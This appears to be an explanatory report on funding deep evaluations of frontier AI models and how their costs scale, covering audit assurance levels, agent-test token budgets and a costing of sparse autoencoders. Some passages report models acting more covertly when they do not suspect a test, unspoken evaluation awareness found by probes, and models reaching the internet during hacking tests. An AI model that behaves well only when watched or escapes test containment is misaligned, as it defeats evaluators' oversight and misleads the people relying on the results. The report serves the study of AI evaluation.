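# Who should pay for deep evaluations of frontier AI models, and how their costs grow

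## What a deep evaluation is and what has to be paid for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and software, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. Small non-profits, government institutes and a few outside companies also do some of this testing. Most outside tests have been short, and most have relied on asking the model questions and reading its answers. A deep evaluation is a long, well-resourced test that uses the model's internals or information that the developer keeps private. Such evaluations are expensive, and nobody has settled who should pay for them.

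Definitions of "frontier" differ. Some laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They grant that a training-compute threshold is easier to administer. But it misses test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task, which a developer can increase to get better results without more training.

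The same proposal defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model or of the organization that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records and technology by a qualified party, who then tells others whether the organization's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard. A deep evaluation can stand alone or supply the technical evidence for an audit.

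### What the evaluator can see

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect and modify the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and read its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes a text. Gray-box access gives part of this, such as the probabilities behind each word the model chooses. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

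Their central argument is that queries can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that a failure is absent. They give the example of a model that might pander to its user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander, while a white-box auditor can check whether its internal state represents whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict the user's politics from the activations, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

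By 2026 a similar but more urgent question was whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization that specializes in AI deception, sets out the evidence. Apollo worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. That experiment already needed more than black-box access, but it caught only suspicions that the model had written down. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, on its model Mythos Preview. It found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.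 An evaluator who sees only text cannot measure that gap. Apollo sells this kind of testing and has an interest in deeper access, though the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum an informative audit needs, because the results reflect how the system will behave in practice and weaker access carries fewer risks. It leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the disagreement is about when a deeper evaluation is worth its cost.

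### How depth varies

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. They give rough cost estimates for these levels, with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
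| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Gray-box access, safety documentation, interviews with staff | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuous monitoring | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

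At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can catch only glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, which can reveal sloppiness and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them, as one country might assume of another under an arms treaty. In January 2026, the authors thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and they expected AAL-3 in early 2027 at best and AAL-4 in late 2027. One of their conditions for AAL-3 is that payment come from a source other than the company under audit.

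Most actual tests have been shallower than the table describes. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the non-profit evaluator METR had two weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about one week to test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5.

The time scale began to change in late 2026. In September, frontier companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this commitment and warns that it may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)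 argues that testing only the finished version is too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

### The four parts of the bill

The first cost is computing, because every test runs the model, usually many times. Developers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word, and a long task can use a great many. Studying the model's internals takes additional computing, for example to train sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into features people can try to interpret. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, but they also expect that rising stakes may justify using more computing on each audit, which could cancel the savings.

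The second part is specialist staff. The same paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. An audit team needs expertise in testing, security and governance, and for some risks also in biology or nuclear weapons. Many of the people who know frontier models best hold shares in the companies that build them, so strict conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the number of people available.

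Secure infrastructure also has to be paid for. A frontier model's weights are valuable to competitors and dangerous in the wrong hands, so developers will not send out copies. Casper and colleagues describe two other ways to give evaluators access. The developer can build an interface that runs the evaluator's analyses on the developer's own servers without releasing the weights, or it can host the evaluators in a secure room on its premises. A third approach uses secure enclaves, sealed sections of a chip that hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. The infrastructure must also contain the model during tests. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during external tests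 of their hacking ability.

The fourth part is the developer's cost of giving access, which does not appear on the evaluator's invoice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists staff time to set up safeguards, employees to oversee the visitors, the risk that trade secrets leak, and possible disruption of the release schedule. For a company in a close race, a delayed release could well cost more than the rest of the evaluation. Developers can also make an evaluation much cheaper by sharing their code. The settings for retraining a large model can take weeks or months to get right, as Casper and colleagues point out, and an auditor who has the developer's code avoids that work.

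The parties may split the costs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes one such split. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for six weeks of on-site work, so it pays its staff from other funds. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices, infrastructure and workspace.

### Who could pay

Donors pay for much of the field. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit, to promote frontier audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of that money came from employees of leading AI companies. Taxpayers fund government testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

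The developer can pay in two ways, which differ in who picks the examiner. Under a developer-pays contract, the company chooses and pays its own examiner. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Under a user fee, the company pays a public body to handle its application or product, and that body assigns the examiner.

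The industry can also pay as a group. A levy is a compulsory charge on a set of firms to fund a supervisor's work as a whole. With a common pool, firms pay into a fund, and an independent body chooses evaluators and pays them from it. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support much more auditing, though they don't recommend a payment model and say there is little evidence on the alternatives. They also mention insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk, and large business customers.

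### Why the market does not settle it

A developer has reason to buy some testing, because it may find faults before they cause costly incidents, and a good report helps win cautious customers. But much of the possible harm falls on others. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss. Economists call this an externality, and it usually leads a firm to spend less on prevention than everyone affected would want.

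Test results are also hard to sell for what they are worth. Once someone publishes a finding, any government, insurer or customer can use it for free, so each would rather let somebody else pay for the test, even though all of them benefit from it. Developers can free-ride in the same way. Evaluators carry what they learn at one company to the next, so a firm that refuses to take part still gets some of the benefit. A firm that pays for a test and waits for the results may fall behind a rival that skips it. These incentives are the main economic argument for making payment compulsory.

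Requiring companies to undergo evaluation still leaves a conflict of interest if they choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors try to limit this risk by keeping any one client below about 10% or 15% of their fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly meet such a limit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors depending on a few large clients.

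Developers can influence evaluators by controlling access and publication as well as by paying them. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Donor funding raises different suspicions. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with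 a strong interest in AI risk.

### Four questions for any arrangement

1. Does it raise enough? By the rough prices above, a dozen AAL-2 audits would cost at least $12 million, before counting what developers spend on giving access.
2. Does it grow with costs? A fixed grant buys less testing each year if models need longer tests and more computing. A charge tied to developers' revenue or computing might keep pace, provided that evaluation costs rise along with it.
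3. Who controls the money? Whoever picks the evaluator, sets the scope and decides on renewal has influence over the findings, even where the funds come from someone else.
4. Who finally bears it? A developer may pass a levy on to its customers through higher prices. Taxes fall partly on people who never use AI, although they too may be among those a dangerous model would harm.

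## Testing AI agents: costs that rise with the length of the task

Computing is the part of the bill that changes fastest, and tests of AI agents use a great deal of it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the result of each step before it takes the next. Breaking into a network or reproducing a scientific paper can take hundreds of steps, so a test of such abilities needs far more tokens than an exam made of questions and answers. The cost follows a simple formula:

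> cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token, plus grading, test environments and human comparison runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks and lets it try each one 8 times, since a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. If each of the 400 attempts uses 10 million tokens at $5 per million, an attempt costs $50 and the whole test costs $20,000. If the tasks are long enough that each attempt needs 1 billion tokens, the test costs $2 million.

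The flat price of $5 per million tokens is a simplification. Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and they give a steep discount on text the model has recently read. A long-running agent rereads its own history at every step, so the savings can be large. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular, reports that hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the flat price, a run that used all 50 million tokens would have cost $250.

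Even so, the costs add up quickly. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents use their time, gave each agent five attempts at each of 14 tasks, with 100 million tokens per attempt. That is 7 billion tokens per agent, or $35,000 at the flat price, and the researchers had already limited the number of tasks to fit their computing budget.

### What published tests have cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which compares agents under common conditions, gives one of the fullest public accounts of what it costs to test them. It reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 sets of tasks, for about $40,000. The runs used about 2.5 billion tokens in total, so each run averaged roughly 115,000 tokens and a little under $2. The tasks were short by the standards of 2026.

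*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one software-repair task on the leaderboard cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the price of the model and on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. A single pass through GAIA, a set of 165 questions that need web research, cost as much as $2,829. Spending more did not reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy more often than not.

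HAL ran most combinations only once. Eight repeats would bring the total to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The article cites a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. Businesses need repeated runs to judge whether an agent is dependable. Tests for dangerous abilities need them too, because an agent that succeeds only once in eight tries can still cause harm, and a single run could miss that success.

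PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, is a better guide to the price of long tasks. It asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, each attempt at a paper cost about $400 in tokens, or $8,000 for the full set. Grading is also a substantial job, since the 20 papers come with 8,316 criteria. *PaperBench* (2025) used another model as the grader, at about $66 per paper, and found this much cheaper than hiring experts. Including graphics processor rental, one evaluation costs about $9,500, and eight repeats cost more than $75,000.

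The cost depends heavily on the choice of grader. The Hugging Face article estimates that grading with o1 itself would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, twice the cost of the attempts. Because many groups could not afford the full version, OpenAI also made a reduced one that costs about $4,200 and examines the agent's code without running it.

### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

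Evaluators have learned to run static tests, which consist of fixed questions, very cheaply. In one large collection of language-model tests, researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. This works because many of the short questions overlap, so a model that gets one right will usually get similar ones right too.

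For agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of about 2 to 3.5. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the task's pass rate. It is highest when half of the agents solve the task and zero when all or none do.

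The saving stops there partly because an agent test often has only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, so fewer can be cut. Each remaining task still needs a complete run, and its result still varies by chance. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that works for one set of agents may give misleading results for another. Tests in which the agent has to train its own model are even harder to shrink, and no general method exists for doing so.

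Ndzomga's shortcut also suits a leaderboard better than a deep evaluation. It preserved the order of the agents well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It was much worse at predicting their actual scores, explaining 90% of the variation under the easiest conditions but only 65% on unfamiliar scaffolds. A safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, which a ranking does not show. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent has solved, where a new danger would first show up.

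Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same tasks, then publish little beyond a final score. The Hugging Face article estimates that reusing full records of expensive tests even once would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. That seems plausible for public tests, but evaluators who test whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons have good reasons to keep their tasks and transcripts private.

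### How many tokens an attempt needs

Evaluators can always save money by stopping each attempt sooner. AISI's Science of Evaluation team studied what they lose by doing so, and *More compute, more capability*, also from AISI, summarizes the results. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes running six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public tests. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether the model's answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

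The team gave the models far more tokens than usual, let them submit up to 999 answers, and had them summarize their earlier work whenever it no longer fit in their context window. The team measured how scores rose as the models used more tokens.

| Test | Subject | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
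| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests are small because evaluators already gave them large budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet the models had almost nothing to gain from a larger one. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam vary too much between models to be taken as precise.

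The main experiment required 23,880 runs, about as many as HAL. If every run had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 329 billion tokens, some 130 times HAL's, and would have cost about $329,000 even at $1 per million tokens. The actual total was lower because many runs could stop at the first correct answer.

For hacking, the researchers added data from earlier AISI tests. In one set of 71 short challenges, ten models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the limit. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

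A low token limit can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On the tasks they could solve, newer models used fewer tokens in only four of the six tests that the researchers compared. An evaluator whose budget stays the same will probably miss more of what new models can do each year.

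Deciding where to stop is harder. In AISI's earlier study with Irregular, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain cost twice as much as the last. Irregular proposed using the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an attack would cost a criminal who wants to limit spending. A hostile government may not care about the cost, so an evaluator worried about governments has to keep testing at budgets beyond that point.

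### A power law linking human time to tokens

AISI also found a pattern that helps to predict these budgets. It compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. The relationship is approximately a power law:

> tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

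A task that takes a person ten times longer needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. For each task, AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so wasteful agents cannot explain the whole trend, and long tasks seem to require some minimum amount of work.

AISI also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. This is a steeper rise than the fitted exponents imply, since under the power law a 40-hour week takes only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour. If an hour's work took 5 million tokens, a week's would take 66 to 200 million, costing $330 to $1,000 at $5 per million. A billion tokens would cost $5,000. The gap may arise because the cheapest successful run costs much less than a typical one, and an evaluator doesn't know in advance which attempt will be the cheapest.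 In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that, on 500 software-repair tasks, experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used. This is some evidence against using human time as a predictor at all. But nearly all of those tasks would take a person less than four hours, and many less than 15 minutes. Over such a narrow range, differences between individual tasks can easily obscure a trend that is clear across tasks lasting from a minute to a week. The power law is probably good enough to budget for a whole set of tasks but poor at predicting any one of them. AISI has so far tested it only on software and hacking.

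### Cheaper models and harder tests

However, the price of AI is falling rapidly. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk based on data from the research group Epoch AI, said that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year and notes that the earlier data did not account for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. For example, scoring 27% on FrontierMath took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

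*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Its evidence is solid for science questions and school-competition mathematics. Software repair is the closest of its three tests to agent work, but that test included so few models that the data are consistent with no fall in prices.

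Evaluators of frontier models don't get most of this saving. The price of a given ability falls partly because smaller, newer models catch up with older, larger ones, but evaluators have to run the newest model to find out what it can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a test stayed flat or went up.

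Waiting for prices to fall is also a poor option, because they fall for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that models anyone can download trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The downloadable models are much cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easy to remove. Cottier argues for testing early for the same reason, and expects doing it thoroughly to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

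AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which makes tasks about 5.9 times as long each year. By the power law, tests that keep up would need roughly 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens per attempt each year. To keep the cost of an attempt constant, the price per token of the *newest* model would have to fall just as fast.

The most recent test suggests that the cost is still low in absolute terms. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports results on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. Its predecessor,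 GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost fell by about 60% from one model to the next. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them extra starting access, so a break-in without that help might cost more.

At $168 each, the 400 attempts in the worked example would cost about $67,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models. The computing cost of a fixed test is falling, but the cost of testing each new frontier model properly is probably rising, though a medium-sized organization can still afford it. Tasks that take weeks could change that. If each attempt used 1 billion tokens, the 400 attempts would cost $400,000 per model, even at a discounted price of $1 per million tokens.

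### Costs that cheaper tokens do not reduce

The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, but the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Evaluators don't have fifty networks like it because they would take 250 months of such work.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time at the first trial. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two of three categories of short hacking challenges, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. Once a model solves every task, the test can't measure how much more the model can do, and the evaluator has to pay for a harder one. If models keep improving at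 this rate, the cost of building each test will be spread over fewer and fewer uses.

Setting up the software is a smaller expense, but it adds up. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built a common system for all nine tests, preparing just one could take a person a week. The system spreads the runs over hundreds of rented computers, which cuts the time from weeks to hours. They also had to discard one agent's results after paying for the runs, because some of the test's answers had leaked into the agent's instructions.

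The cost of human comparison runs grows in proportion to the length of the task. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, has seven tasks of up to eight hours each, and the computers for one pass by an agent cost between $140 and $840. Experts made 71 attempts for the human baseline, which is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. At the same rate, having three people do each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours and cost $600,000. An evaluator can estimate the times instead, as AISI did for The Last Ones, but then the power law and every claim about how many hours of work a model can do depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

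Some test materials are expensive because other buyers want them. In July 2026, Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking test. Models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, many times what the computing costs. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it could also allow a hacking agent to attack other people's computers.

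Finally, long tasks take time, and evaluators cannot always get more of it by spending more. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Only two runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median would fit into four days back to back, so anyone who wants 400 attempts has to run hundreds at once. That is impossible on a capped connection unless the developer agrees to raise the cap.

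## Examining a model's internals: a costing for a large model

Unlike an agent test, which needs only the model's replies, a white-box audit also needs its weights and activations, so the cost depends on the model's size and shape. Someone first has to load the weights onto a group of connected chips. Software then runs a large body of text through the model and records its activations. The auditor uses these recordings to train probes for particular properties, such as whether a reply is a lie, and perhaps sparse autoencoders, which look for features the auditor hasn't specified in advance. The auditor may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities it doesn't show in ordinary tests. Finally, people have to interpret the results.

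### The formulas

Three rules of thumb cover most of the computing and storage:

> reading text (a forward pass) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
>
> fine-tuning ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens
>
> storage = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Parameters are the model's individual weights. The active parameters are the ones used for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. Training also requires calculating how each parameter should change, which adds about four more operations and brings the factor to 6. The width is the number of activations a layer passes on for each token.

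A sparse autoencoder has parameters of its own. Its encoder turns one layer's activations into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the few that remain. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained theirs to minimize

> squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × number of active features

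A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody knows the best value beforehand, so researchers usually train several versions. The encoder and decoder each hold width × features numbers, so training one version for one layer takes about 6 × (2 × width × features) × tokens operations. This formula includes the model's width but not its total size.

### A worked illustration

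Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and 100 layers of width 16,384. The auditor runs 10 billion tokens through it, stores each activation in 2 bytes and wants to extract one million features from each layer. The auditor rents graphics processors (GPUs) for $2.50 an hour each. Each GPU does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. These figures are all assumptions, so the results are estimates.

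The forward pass takes 2 × 10^21 operations, or about 1,390 GPU-hours, and costs about $3,500. The activations fill about 330 terabytes per layer, or 33 petabytes for the whole model. An autoencoder for one layer has 33 billion parameters and costs about $3,400 to train, nearly as much as running all the text through the entire model. Autoencoders for all 100 layers cost about $340,000.

Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would cost only about $100. A simple probe has one weight per activation, 16,384 in all, and might need a few thousand recorded conversations. If those come to 3 million tokens, the computation would cost about a dollar.

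Chip rental prices have risen above the $2.50 an hour used in the illustration. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, which adds 18% to every computing cost. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour, so it would have to do 3.2 times as much useful work per hour to match the H100 on cost. Advertised prices are also higher than transaction prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. The full set of autoencoders would cost $374,000 at the $2.74 transaction price and $482,000 at the advertised price.

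When a model grows tenfold, the increase in cost depends on how it grows. If the developer keeps the same number and width of layers and only adds computation per token within each layer, the forward pass costs ten times as much, while storage and autoencoders cost the same as before. If the number and width of layers grow in proportion, each increases by a factor of about 2.15, the cube root of ten. The table uses the second case and a price of $2.95.

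| Estimate | 100 billion active parameters | 1 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, 10 billion tokens | $4,100 | $41,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | $120 | $1,200 |
| Activations, one layer | 330 terabytes | 710 terabytes |
| Activations, all layers | 33 petabytes | 152 petabytes |
| Autoencoders, 1 million features per layer | $400,000 | $1.9 million |
| Autoencoders, 10 million features per layer | $4 million | $19 million |

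The last row matters because a more capable model probably represents more concepts, and a small autoencoder misses features that a larger one would find. If the number of features has to grow with the model, autoencoders for a model ten times as large cost about 46 times as much.

Storage can cost more than any of this. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all 33 petabytes of activations costs about $655,000 a month, while producing them again costs $4,100. An auditor who pays such prices should record a few layers at a time, or train the autoencoders while the model runs and store nothing. Lieberum and colleagues at Google, however, calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. Google owns its disks and probably pays far less than a cloud customer, and the team wanted to be able to retrain autoencoders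 at any time. They agree that producing activations as needed is better when the settings are known in advance or disk space is short.

### Google's autoencoders as a check

Gemma Scope, from 2024, gives measured figures to compare with these formulas. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have between about 2 and 27 billion parameters, and found more than 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the activations from 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 10% more than a terabyte). With that model's width of 3,584 and the 4 bytes the team used per number, the storage formula gives 104 tebibytes, close to the reported figure.

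The computing formula also gives a total close to what the project used. Applied to the project's list of autoencoders, it gives between 5 and 6 × 10^22 operations. The project used over 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, or a little over 6 × 10^22 operations. The assumed chip speed is reasonable too, since the team measured about 51% of peak speed in one of its setups. To reach that speed, the team had to build shared servers, because training a single autoencoder without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second.

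At $2.95 an hour and the speed assumed in the illustration, Gemma Scope's computing would cost about $130,000, which is cheap for the whole project. But the illustration's own estimate of $400,000 looks optimistic, because it covers only one autoencoder per layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three locations in each layer and released about five versions of most of them, with different values of λ. Fifteen autoencoders per layer would raise the illustration's cost to about $6 million.

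For the next release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, up from roughly 22, and more than a trillion trained parameters. The models it covers are still small, at 27 billion parameters or fewer. The project's paper, *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes an additional expense. Some features are spread over several layers, so the team also trained networks that take many layers at once. In a simple version, both the computing and the number of parameters grow with the square of the number of layers. Special software reduced the growth in computing to roughly linear, but all the parameters still had to be stored.

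For the 100-layer model in the illustration, a network whose features help to rebuild every later layer would have about 84 trillion parameters. Storing them at 2 bytes each would take the memory of about 2,100 H100s, and training the network the straightforward way would cost about $10 million. McDougall and colleagues trained such networks across all layers only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For their larger models, they used four layers at fixed depths.

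The next step is to interpret the features. Gemma Scope 2 used a language model for this. The model was given texts in which a feature was active and texts in which it wasn't, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then used that explanation to predict which other texts would activate it. The illustration has 100 million features. If explaining and checking each one took 2,000 tokens at $5 per million tokens, labeling them all would cost $1 million, more than twice as much as training the autoencoders. In practice an auditor would label only the features active on texts of interest, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

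### Keeping the model running

The illustration includes only the cost of the hours when the chips are computing. But an auditor tries something, thinks about the result and then tries something else, and the model has to stay loaded throughout. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory. All the parameters have to be held in memory, including those that are inactive for a given token.

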